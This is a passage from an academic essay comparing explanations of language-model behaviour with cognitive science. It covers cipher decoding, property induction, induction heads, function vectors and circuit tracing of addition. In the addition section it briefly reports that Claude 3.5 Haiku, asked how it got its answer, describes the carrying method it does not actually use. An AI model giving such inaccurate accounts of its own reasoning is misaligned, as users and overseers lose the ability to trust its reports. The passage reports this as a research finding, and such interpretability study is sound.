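Difficulty alone does not explain these differences. A shift of 2 is barely harder than a shift of 1, but GPT-4 scored at least 50 per cent on shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and below 3 per cent on all the others. Those three shifts are the most common in web text (Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people in online forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers). When GPT-4 counted letters, its accuracy was more closely related to how often a number appears in text than to the number's size. Sorting provides a control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions.

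The kind of mistake also fits the analysis. The less a model has learned about a task, the more it should fall back on text that is probable in general. When GPT-4 decoded ciphers with a shift of 10, its answers bore little relation to the message and were often famous sayings. It decoded a sentence about a university professor as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

The same tendency appears in networks with different designs. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares three kinds of network trained on the same text, only one of them a transformer. Three measures explained up to 98 per cent of the variance in the models' behaviour: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how close it is in meaning to the context. This suggests that the training text and objective account for much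 of what such models do, whatever the mechanism.

### Models trained to reason

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in 2024, was an early model trained for more than prediction. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach it to work through a problem in writing before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 did much better than earlier models on rare tasks, and about as well on those as on common ones. But its accuracy on rot-13 still fell from 92 per cent for the most probable sentences to 47 per cent for the least probable.

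Scores close to 100 per cent could have hidden the effect of how common a task was, so the researchers made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. The researchers also counted the tokens o1 produced while reasoning. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more tokens for second letters, which people rarely use to form acronyms. Psychologists use reaction times in a similar way when everyone gets the answers right.

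These models are old, so the results are weak evidence about which ciphers current models can solve. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder than others, which could still be true of a model that solves them all. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests prompts that spell out a strategy for a task. These prompts improved decoding most for uncommon shifts, perhaps because they explained how to continue from Z back to A. They also helped weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini at its low setting.

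The explanation of o1 is less impressive than the original one. McCoy and colleagues attribute o1's improvement to its training in reasoning, and they attribute its remaining sensitivity to its training in prediction. If the sensitivity had disappeared, they could have attributed that to the reasoning training too. Without an estimate of how strongly each kind of training affects a model, the analysis fits almost any result.

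### From robins to birds

Property induction is an inference from some things having a property to others having it. If robins have sesamoid bones, do all birds? No answer follows with certainty, but people agree fairly well on which arguments are stronger. In 1990 Daniel Osherson and colleagues described a set of such patterns, including these:

- Similarity: a property of robins extends more readily to sparrows than to geese.
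- Diversity: hippos and hamsters together support a conclusion about all mammals better than hippos and rhinos do.
- Non-monotonicity: an extra premise can weaken an argument. People are less willing to conclude that bees have a property of flies if they learn that orangutans have it too.

Their similarity-coverage model explains all three:

strength = α × similarity + (1 − α) × coverage

Similarity here means how similar the conclusion is to its closest premise. Coverage is calculated over the smallest category that includes all the premises and the conclusion, and is the average similarity of each member to its closest premise. Suppose α is 0.5, the similarity between flies and bees is 0.8, and flies' coverage of insects is 0.7. The argument from flies to bees then has a strength of 0.75. Adding orangutans as a premise widens the category to animals. If flies and orangutans have a coverage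 of only 0.4 for animals, the strength falls to 0.6.

The similarity-coverage model is a functional analysis, since it breaks the judgement about which animals share a property into simpler judgements. A Bayesian account instead explains why such judgements make sense, by considering how somebody chose the examples. Suppose there are 100 kinds of mammal, five of them big cats, and a speaker picks examples at random from the animals with the property. If all mammals have it, there is a 5 per cent chance that the first example is a big cat and a 0.2 per cent chance that the first two are. If only big cats have it, both chances are 100 per cent. Hearing about lions as well as tigers should therefore make us more inclined to think the property belongs only to big cats. The similarity-coverage model cannot produce this result, because adding a second mammal never reduces how well the examples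 cover mammals as a whole.

In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) had 110 people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose the stronger of two arguments about mammals, birds or vehicles. GPT-3.5 often seemed to respond to the order of the arguments. GPT-4 agreed with people about similarity and several other patterns. Neither people nor GPT-4 quite matched the theory's predictions about diversity. People showed no diversity effect, possibly because they saw such a wide range of examples. GPT-4 showed one for conclusions about all mammals or all birds, but not for conclusions about a single kind of animal.

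*Making sense of transformer success* reports that both models failed on non-monotonicity, though GPT-4's results were mixed. GPT-4 mostly agreed with people that adding a rabbit weakens an argument from crows and peacocks to all birds. When the conclusion was about a single kind, as with the bees, it preferred the argument with the extra premise, and in its written reasoning it often treated more examples as better evidence. Han and colleagues suggest that it may not have considered how someone chose the premises.

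In a second experiment, 610 people rated arguments one at a time. For conclusions about a single kind, GPT-4's ratings matched people's nearly as well as the similarity-coverage model did. For conclusions about whole categories, GPT-3.5 unexpectedly did better than GPT-4. Han and colleagues suspected that training on human feedback had made GPT-4 reluctant to go beyond established facts, an explanation they found plausible "in retrospect".

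A model can make the same judgements as people without facing the same problem. A person who generalises well from robins to sparrows learns something useful about birds, but a model that predicts human writing well will tend to reproduce such judgements whether or not they are useful to it.

### Memorising urns or learning from the prompt

Rational analysis has also produced precise predictions about artificial networks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, used it to explain in-context learning. They trained small transformers on artificial problems. In one, a sequence of balls is drawn from one of D urns, each with its own mix of colours, and the model predicts the colour of the next ball.

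Suppose a model is trained to predict the colour of the next ball in sequences drawn from one of two urns, one 90 per cent red and the other half red. It could memorise the urns and work out which one the balls probably came from, or it could generalise by estimating the mix from the balls alone, as if any mix were possible. If a sequence starts with three red balls and a blue one, memorising gives red a 72 per cent chance of coming next, and generalising gives it 67 per cent. Memorising gives better predictions on the training urns, but only generalising works well on new ones.

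With many urns, the transformers behaved as if they were generalising, although memorising would have served the objective better. With a moderate number, they generalised at first and later switched to memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues explain both results as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity:

log odds of memorising = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training sequences, and ΔK is the penalty for its greater complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs, and a parameter β sets how steeply the penalty rises with complexity. Memorising requires a description of every urn, so the penalty grows with the number of urns. It outweighs the advantage in accuracy early in training, but that advantage can overcome it later.

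The predicted behaviour is an average of the two strategies, weighted by these odds. The formula has only three parameters to fit, α, β and γ, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the transformers' predictions in the urn problem. It also predicted that doubling the number of urns would more than double the training needed before a model switched to memorising. This held for most of the range, but the last two measured switches departed from the predicted curve. The study covers small networks and problems where two strategies account for nearly all the behaviour, so it does not show that the same formula describes commercial language models.

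Wurgaft and colleagues did not examine the weights. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* reports that networks trained on prediction encode the quantities an ideal Bayesian predictor would need. The evidence comes from probes, which cannot show that the networks use those quantities.

### A recorded objective and a conjectured one

People wrote down a language model's objective, whereas Anderson had to guess what human memory is for. Explaining a model is therefore easier to start, but it also requires a description of the environment. McCoy and colleagues did not have GPT-4's training data, so they counted ciphers in a public collection of web text. Rot-13 was by far the most common there, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3, and they could only suggest that its training data might have been different. Schooler's headlines were a similar substitute for everything people need to remember.

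Researchers can also retrain a model on a different problem. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the number of urns and found that the model's strategy changed, which is direct evidence that the problem shaped the system. Psychologists can change what people need to remember during an experiment, but they cannot rerun people's evolution or upbringing. Chater and Oaksford leave open whether evolution or learning adapted people to their environment. The explanation of a model can therefore have stronger support, but it is the same type of explanation, deriving behaviour from a goal, an environment and some limits.

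Knowing the objective does not tell us everything a model has learned. *Making sense of transformer success* calls the error in predicting the next word "irrelevant" compared with what models learn from it, and cites David Chalmers's observation that organisms acquired sight and flight because evolution favoured fitness. The cipher results show that the objective is relevant to a model's mistakes, but not that one could have worked out all the model's abilities from it.

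Critics of rational analysis complain that a theorist can invent an environment to fit the data. Chater and Oaksford themselves ask whether many plausible analyses might always fit the same results. A recorded objective reduces the theorist's freedom, but the freedom returns when a model has gone through several kinds of training, as the explanations of o1 and of GPT-4's ratings show. Wurgaft and colleagues also had to assume a preference for simplicity, because otherwise generalising would not count as the best response to the training data. For both models and people, the best defence is to predict something new, as the analyses of the urns and the selection task did, or to measure the assumptions separately. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes a way to measure them using strings of random letters. No shift explains a random string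 better than any other, so if a model consistently favours some shifts, the preference must come from the model.

Explanations of people and of models share a form that is missing from the argument for the continuity claim. This does not make the systems alike, and McCoy and colleagues use the same form of explanation to argue that we should treat language models as a distinct type of system rather than evaluate them as if they were human. Researchers in both fields use behavioural tests and count how often things occur, but only those who study models can repeat the training under other conditions. Standards vary within each field as well as between them. Anderson, like Wurgaft and colleagues, predicts the shape of a curve, while McCoy and colleagues mostly predict which of two cases will be harder. Chater and Oaksford want to explain why human thought succeeds and to show that some apparent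 errors are reasonable. Wurgaft and colleagues also want to know why a learner's behaviour makes sense, whereas McCoy and colleagues want to find out where models fail so that people can use them more carefully.

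## Induction heads: a mechanism for learning from the prompt

Wurgaft and colleagues explained why a small transformer should memorise urns or generalise from the prompt, but not how its parts do either. The best-known candidate for the mechanism behind in-context learning is the induction head, which is the main example of a mechanism in *Making sense of transformer success*. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more probable. Researchers can derive how it works from the weights in very small models, but they disagree about how much of in-context learning it accounts for in larger ones.

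### Two circuits in a single layer

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with one or two layers and no feed-forward blocks, and ignored normalisation. In such a network, every step except softmax is linear, so one can multiply the matrices together and read the result as a relation between tokens.

Let t_j be a column of zeros with a single 1 that marks which vocabulary item stands at position j. W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U the unembedding matrix. A head's query at position i is W_Q W_E t_i, and its key at position j is W_K W_E t_j. Leaving aside information about position and the division by √d, the attention score is the dot product of the two:

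score(i, j) = t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E) t_j

The product in brackets is the query-key circuit. It contains one number for every pair of vocabulary items, which gives how strongly the head attends from the first to the second. Softmax turns the scores into weights A_ij, and the head then adds this to the scores for the next token:

Σ_j A_ij (W_U W_O W_V W_E) t_j

The product in these brackets is the output-value circuit. It too has one number for every pair of items, but here the number gives how much attending to the first raises or lowers the score of the second as the next token. The whole one-layer network is a direct path plus the sum over its heads h:

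next-token scores at i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E) t_j

This analysis makes the network's whole procedure visible. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each circuit is a table of 2.5 billion numbers, and Elhage and colleagues compare understanding it to understanding a large database.

The equations also predict a kind of mistake. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". It must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in", because the output-value circuit depends only on the token the head attends to ("keep"), not on the current one ("in" or "at"). Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

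In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied: attending to a token made the same token more likely to come next. The evidence is the eigenvalues of each head's output-value circuit, which are mostly positive when groups of tokens raise their own scores. This test measures copying on average, so a circuit can pass it even if some tokens lower their own scores. This copying is a crude form of in-context learning. The query-key circuit limits it to places where the copied token would be plausible, but that plausibility is fixed for each pair of tokens and doesn't depend on what followed the current token earlier in the prompt.

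### How two layers continue a pattern

A head in the second layer can use what the first layer has added to the residual stream. Suppose a first-layer head always attends to the previous position, and let W_OV stand for its product W_O W_V. The vector at position j is then

x_j = W_E t_j + W_OV W_E t_{j−1}

If a second-layer head uses this vector for its key, and we write W_QK for its product W_Qᵀ W_K, its attention score becomes

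score(i, j) = t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E) t_j + t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E) t_{j−1}

The second term is new, and it compares the current token with the token *before* position j. If its matrix has large values where the two tokens are the same, the head attends to the token that came after an earlier copy of the current token. An output-value circuit that copies then makes the model more likely to predict that token next. The resulting rule is "A B … A, so B".

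In a hypothetical example with the five words "light cat table water cat", a match scores 4 and everything else scores 0.

| Position | Token | What the first-layer head adds | Score against the last "cat" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | light | nothing useful | 0 | 2% |
| 2 | cat | the previous token was "light" | 0 | 2% |
| 3 | table | the previous token was "cat" | 4 | 93% |
| 4 | water | the previous token was "table" | 0 | 2% |
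| 5 | cat | the previous token was "water" | 0 | 2% |

The second-layer head attends mostly to position 3 and copies the token there, so the network predicts "table". The rule doesn't depend on any particular word, so it should work on any sequence. Elhage and colleagues tested this with random tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended to the right positions. When the current token has not occurred before, an induction head attends to the start of the text and adds hardly anything.

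To find out which heads work together, they calculated a composition score from the weights:

composition = ‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 0 if the earlier head writes only in directions that don't affect the later head's keys, and it cannot exceed 1. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the value expected from random matrices. This score is for keys, and there are similar scores for queries and values.

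In the published diagram, only one first-layer head seemed to compose with later heads. Chris Olah later reported that this was the result of a software error, in which the code measured something so specific to induction heads that it filtered out other connections. The corrected scores show that two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic account still holds, but the mechanism in that network has more parts than first described.

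### From a small circuit to a large claim

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might do most of the in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones:

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A score of −0.4 means that the model gives the 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the 50th, on a geometric average.

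"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports on 34 models followed through training. In models with more than one layer, the gain from context stayed below 0.15 until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It then rose abruptly to about 0.4 by about 5 billion tokens and stayed roughly constant. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither the abrupt rise nor induction heads. The change also brought mistakes one would expect from induction heads. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at predicting repetitions of "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

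Two things that appear together may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues point out that a model might at this stage learn to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads possible and other mechanisms too. They therefore changed the architecture so that each key contained some of the previous token's key:

k_j′ = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

α is a trained parameter, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. This "smeared key" lets a head match the previous token without relying on an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner than they had without it.

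They also removed attention heads from trained models. In small models without feed-forward blocks, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues call these ablations by far their strongest evidence, but they had none for their full-scale models. They graded their evidence as a whole like this:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward blocks | Large models |
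|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

*Making sense of transformer success* calls the arguments "compelling" and relies on the timing and the smeared-key experiment. Olsson and colleagues rate the timing as only correlational evidence for models of every size, and the smeared-key experiment as weak evidence about large models.

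Their case for large models also rests on examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found heads that copy random sequences but also do more abstract things. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, one head attends to the earlier word whose translation should come next. Another works on lines such as "April lion: 0" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than copy, but a few chosen heads cannot show how much more they do.

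### Two kinds of in-context learning

Brown and colleagues had used "in-context learning" differently, to mean getting better at a task from a few worked examples. If a prompt reads "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", the right answer appears nowhere in it, so a head that only copies cannot supply it. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* reported that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) describes how researchers test such a vector by adding it to a prompt without examples and checking whether the model then performs the task.

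Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that these no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how far this restored the right answer:

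function-vector score = p(right answer, head replaced) − p(right answer, shuffled prompt)

Removing induction heads made models worse at few-shot tasks, as earlier studies had found. But heads that score highly as induction heads also tend to score fairly highly as function-vector heads, and vice versa. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters did about as well as when random heads were removed. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still made the models much worse, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size.

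By the older measure, however, removing induction heads from models with more than 345 million parameters reduced the gain from a longer context more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference was smaller in larger models. Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from using one name for two capacities. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three further models. The two that had gained layers during training or ran some of their layers repeatedly relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did.

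The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because researchers identify them by their effect on few-shot tasks but identify induction heads by where they attend in random text. Yin and Steinhardt selected the heads on different tasks from those they used to test the models, which reduces this bias but does not remove it. Their control also leaves in place the heads that are of both types. It therefore shows that large models can do the tasks without their *pure* induction heads, but matching and copying may still contribute through the heads of both types.

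In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that the simpler induction mechanism helps models learn the more complex function-vector one. Nobody has yet tested this by blocking induction heads during training and seeing whether function vectors still develop.

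Function-vector heads are also an incomplete explanation. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some of them work against the right answer. Attention heads don't fully explain copying either. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from small models and then, for comparison, the feed-forward block in the same layer. In the smallest model, removing the block impaired in-context copying more than removing the head did.

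On present evidence, induction heads explain nearly all of the gain from context in small attention-only models. In larger models they explain the repetition of sequences and part of the gain from a long context, but little of few-shot learning apart from what the mixed heads contribute. Yin and Steinhardt's largest models are far smaller than GPT-3, so it is uncertain how much induction heads explain in current commercial models. Barez and colleagues observe that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but still works by retrieving a token from a matching earlier passage.

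### Whether it meets the definition

The induction circuit fits Machamer, Darden and Craver's definition of a mechanism well. Its entities are two attention heads and the vectors in the residual stream, and its activities are attending, matching and copying. It starts when a token recurs and finishes by raising the score of the token that followed it earlier. Its organisation also matters, because if the two heads swapped layers, the keys would contain nothing about the previous token, leaving nothing to match.

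*Making sense of transformer success* also counts the circuits and matrices among the entities. This is doubtful for the query-key circuit, because a running transformer never multiplies those matrices together, as doing so would be extremely slow. The circuit describes what a head does and is not an additional part of the network.

The paper places the induction head in a hierarchy, with copying and prefix matching (finding the earlier copy) below it and in-context learning above. Separating copying from matching is sound, because they depend on different matrices. Whether in-context learning belongs above the head depends on what the term means. Induction heads are part of whatever produces the gain from a longer context, but in larger models they may contribute little to few-shot learning.

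The paper then suggests that in-context learning is itself a mechanism sketch because, although it is a capacity of the whole system, its description mentions tokens, contexts and mappings, which are also components of the mechanism. This seems to confuse what needs explaining with the explanation. A description of a capacity nearly always mentions inputs and outputs, but mentioning them does not explain the steps between. For example, "People can recall a list of words" mentions words but is not a sketch of how memory works.

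A real sketch of the mechanism would include heads that extract the task from the examples, later components that apply it to the new item, and an explicit note that nobody yet knows how the second step works. Function vectors fill in part of this sketch. Few-shot learning and the gain from a longer context depend on partly different heads, so a single sketch for both would probably be wrong.

*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* draws on the philosophy of neuroscience to sort explanations of in-context learning, partly by the period they cover. The account of matching and copying so far explains how a finished head works, but other studies explain how it forms. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, held chosen activations fixed throughout training and found three smaller circuits whose interaction produces the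 sudden change. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, simplified the transformer and the task until they could prove that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. In practice, only three of those dimensions mattered for the head's emergence. The time the head took to emerge grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would roughly quadruple the time.

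### A synapse that strengthens

Philosophers of neuroscience often illustrate mechanistic explanation with long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons. Timothy Bliss and Terje Lømo described it in 1973, after brief bursts of rapid stimulation had strengthened connections in the hippocampus of rabbits for hours. In its best-studied form it works as follows:

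1. The first neuron releases glutamate, which binds to two kinds of receptor on the second neuron, AMPA and NMDA receptors.
2. Magnesium ions normally block the NMDA receptor's channel. They leave it only if the second neuron is already strongly active.
3. Calcium then flows in through the open channel and activates enzymes.
4. The enzymes make the AMPA receptors more effective and bring more of them to the synapse, so the same signal later has a larger effect.

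Craver explains levels with the example of a rat learning where a platform is hidden under the water of a pool. The rat's hippocampus forms a map of the pool, synapses in the hippocampus grow stronger, and receptors at those synapses open. Each of these processes helps make up the one before it.

In 1986 Richard Morris and colleagues gave rats a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, and the rats had trouble learning the location of a platform in a pool. In 1996, mice that lacked the receptor in one part of the hippocampus showed no potentiation there and had poor spatial memory. But two groups had reported in 1995 that rats with earlier practice in a pool could learn a new platform's location despite such a drug. The blocked receptors may have mattered for learning what the task required as well as for remembering a place. Neuroscientists understand the synaptic mechanism in great detail, but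 performance in the pool depends on several abilities, and they have had to work out which of these the mechanism supports. Yin and Steinhardt faced much the same difficulty when they separated two capacities that shared a name.

Potentiation changes the connections between neurons and can last for weeks, whereas an induction head leaves the model's weights unchanged and can retrieve information only while the text remains in the context. Induction heads therefore explain something closer to how a person uses what they have just read than to how they come to remember it a month later.

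### Recalling a list of words

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares induction heads with human memory more directly. In a free-recall experiment, people study a list of words and then name them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to name another that was near it in the list, more often one that came after it than before it.

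The contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) explains this by a context that changes slowly as the words go by:

t_i = ρ t_{i−1} + β t_i^IN

Here t_i is the context after word i, t_i^IN is what that word contributes, and ρ keeps the context's length at 1. If β is 0.7 and the words have nothing in common, ρ is about 0.71, and the last three words have weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.36 in the context, starting with the latest. When someone recalls "cat", they also retrieve the context in which they studied it. That context resembles the contexts of neighbouring words, so those words tend to come to mind next. Words studied after "cat" are more likely to come to mind than words studied before it, because "cat" became part of their context.

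Ji-An and colleagues show that this has the same structure as a second type of induction circuit, which Olsson and colleagues had seen signs of in GPT-2. The first head in this circuit finds the earlier copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the second attends to the next position. In CMR, the retrieved context has the same role as the position. However, CMR updates its context one word at a time, whereas a transformer can process all positions at once.

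They then fitted CMR to the attention scores of heads in 12 models. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The fitted values of β were in the range found for people. Removing the 10% of heads most like CMR made most models gain less from context. Ji-An and colleagues caution that other properties of these heads could be responsible, and that it is unclear whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger transformers.

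The models' output looks less human than the attention scores. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave models 500 common words in random order and then repeated the middle word. People would be more likely to recall words from either side of it, and this likelihood would fall gradually with distance. In five of the eight models, the probability peaked at the word that had come next in the list, with almost no increase for other nearby words, which is closer to reciting the list in order. Llama 3.1 hardly showed this pattern. In the instruction-trained version of Qwen 2.5, the probability of the next word fell from 0.42 per cent with one induction head removed to 0.02 per cent with 100 removed.

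One likely reason for the discrepancy is that Ji-An and colleagues fitted the scores before softmax, and softmax exaggerates the difference between the highest score and its neighbours. CMR can also produce strict recitation if β is 1, so a good fit is evidence of human-like recall only if β is clearly below 1. CMR is therefore a promising description of what some heads compute, but the evidence that it describes the models' behaviour is weak. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) continues this work by locating information about order in particular heads.

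### Heads and synapses on the four respects

The induction head is the continuity claim's best example of a shared form of explanation. The explanations of the induction head and of long-term potentiation both identify parts, describe what each does, and relate the result to a larger capacity. The first explanation stops at matrix multiplication and the second at molecules, and only the second specifies a physical structure. CMR adds a functional analysis from psychology that may also partly apply to some attention heads.

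Olsson and colleagues compare their methods with those of neuroscientists, who follow how brains develop, study injuries and disturb brain activity in animals. The comparison is fair for most of their methods, but Elhage and colleagues derived the rule by multiplying weights, and neuroscientists have no equivalent method for a working hippocampus.

Researchers in the two fields apply much the same standard here, unlike for entity tracking or theory of mind. Both groups expect evidence from interventions, and both have seen better controls cast doubt on an early claim about how much a mechanism explains. Deriving a mechanism from a network's weights sets a higher standard than anything in the study of memory, but this has been done only for networks too small to be useful.

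The two lines of research overlap least in their aims. Memory researchers want to know how animals and people remember, and sometimes why they forget. Olsson and colleagues hoped that understanding one sudden change during training would help people anticipate dangerous abilities that appear just as suddenly.

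## Mental arithmetic: learned features and traced circuits

Induction heads are easy to identify because the transformer's design divides attention into heads. The design divides the feed-forward blocks only into neurons, and for several years most interpretability researchers thought single neurons responded to too many unrelated things to be useful parts of an explanation. So to explain how a model adds, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trained a second network to find better parts. Addition is a good test of those parts because there are only 10,000 ways to pair two numbers below 100, so researchers can check what a part does on every pair. Psychologists have also studied human addition for over half a century.

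### From neurons to features

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation for such mixtures is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons. This works if only a few things are present at once.

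A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these combinations. Its encoder turns a layer's activation vector x into a list of feature activations f, usually much longer than x, and its decoder rebuilds x from the list:

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b_d and b_e are learned constants. Each column of W_d is the direction in activation space that belongs to one feature. Training minimises the error of the copy plus a penalty on the total activity of the features:

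loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and the decoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Activating the first two features at 3 and 4 rebuilds the vector exactly, with a total activity of 7. Activating only the third at 5 does too, with a total of 5, so the penalty favours using the third feature alone. Bricken and colleagues mainly studied an autoencoder that described 512 neurons with 4,096 features, and found most of the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

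### Tracing a sum

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a relative of the autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and predict what the feed-forward blocks at that layer and later ones will add to it. Putting the transcoder in place of the blocks gives a "replacement model" built from features. For a given prompt, the researchers fix the attention weights and the normalisation at the original model's values, and add error terms to make up for whatever the features miss. The influence of one feature s on a later feature t is then a simple product:

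influence(s → t) = activity of s × weight from s to t

The influences on t add up to its input, and t becomes active if the input passes a threshold. An attribution graph is a diagram of these influences, from the words of the prompt to the predicted token. It can have millions of connections, so a program removes the least important nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

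Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, using 30 million features. Given "calc: 36+59=", the model answers 95. In the graph, it works out the rough size and the last digit in parallel:

| Pathway | What it takes from the numbers | How it combines them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
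| Approximate | One is near 36, the other near 60 | "near 36 plus near 60" | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | One ends in 6, the other in 9 | "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | The sum ends in 5 |

Later features combine the two results to get 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5. The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision. The model does not need to carry a 1, but when someone asks how it got the answer, it describes the method taught in school, which requires carrying.

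The features that combine two numbers work like entries in a memorised addition table, and there is a mathematical reason for having them. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no feature can detect in one step that the sum is 5, and the model needs intermediate features for particular pairs of numbers.

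An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model by reversing the sign of chosen features. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit pathway but hardly changed the approximate one, and the model answered 98. That answer looks like 9 + 9 with the tens digit unchanged, but the same reasoning fails for the 9, where reversing the features should give 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, and the model answered 91. Reversing the features for rough size did not change the last-digit pathway. The tests are therefore good evidence that the pathways are separate, but weaker evidence about what each feature contributes. Ameisen and colleagues usually chose the layers where an intervention had the largest effect, which makes the results look somewhat cleaner.

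The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in ordinary text, such as a list of references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. An account that applied only to prompts written as sums would not have predicted this change.

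Addition is one of the method's successes, but Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In Haiku, the features reconstruct the feed-forward blocks' output with an average error of about 22 per cent. And because the method fixes the attention weights, it cannot explain an induction head. If a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word.

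### How people add

Psychologists cannot trace a sum through a brain in this way, so they infer the steps from how long people take and how they go wrong. In 1972 Guy Groen and John Parkman found that young children's response times on single-digit sums rose with the smaller of the two numbers, m and n:

time = a + b × min(m, n)

We would expect this if children start from the larger number and count up by the smaller, taking time b for each count. The value of b was about 0.4 seconds in the children but only about 0.02 seconds in adults, too fast for counting. Groen and Parkman suggested that adults usually remember the answer but count about one time in twenty, which would give an average of 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 seconds.

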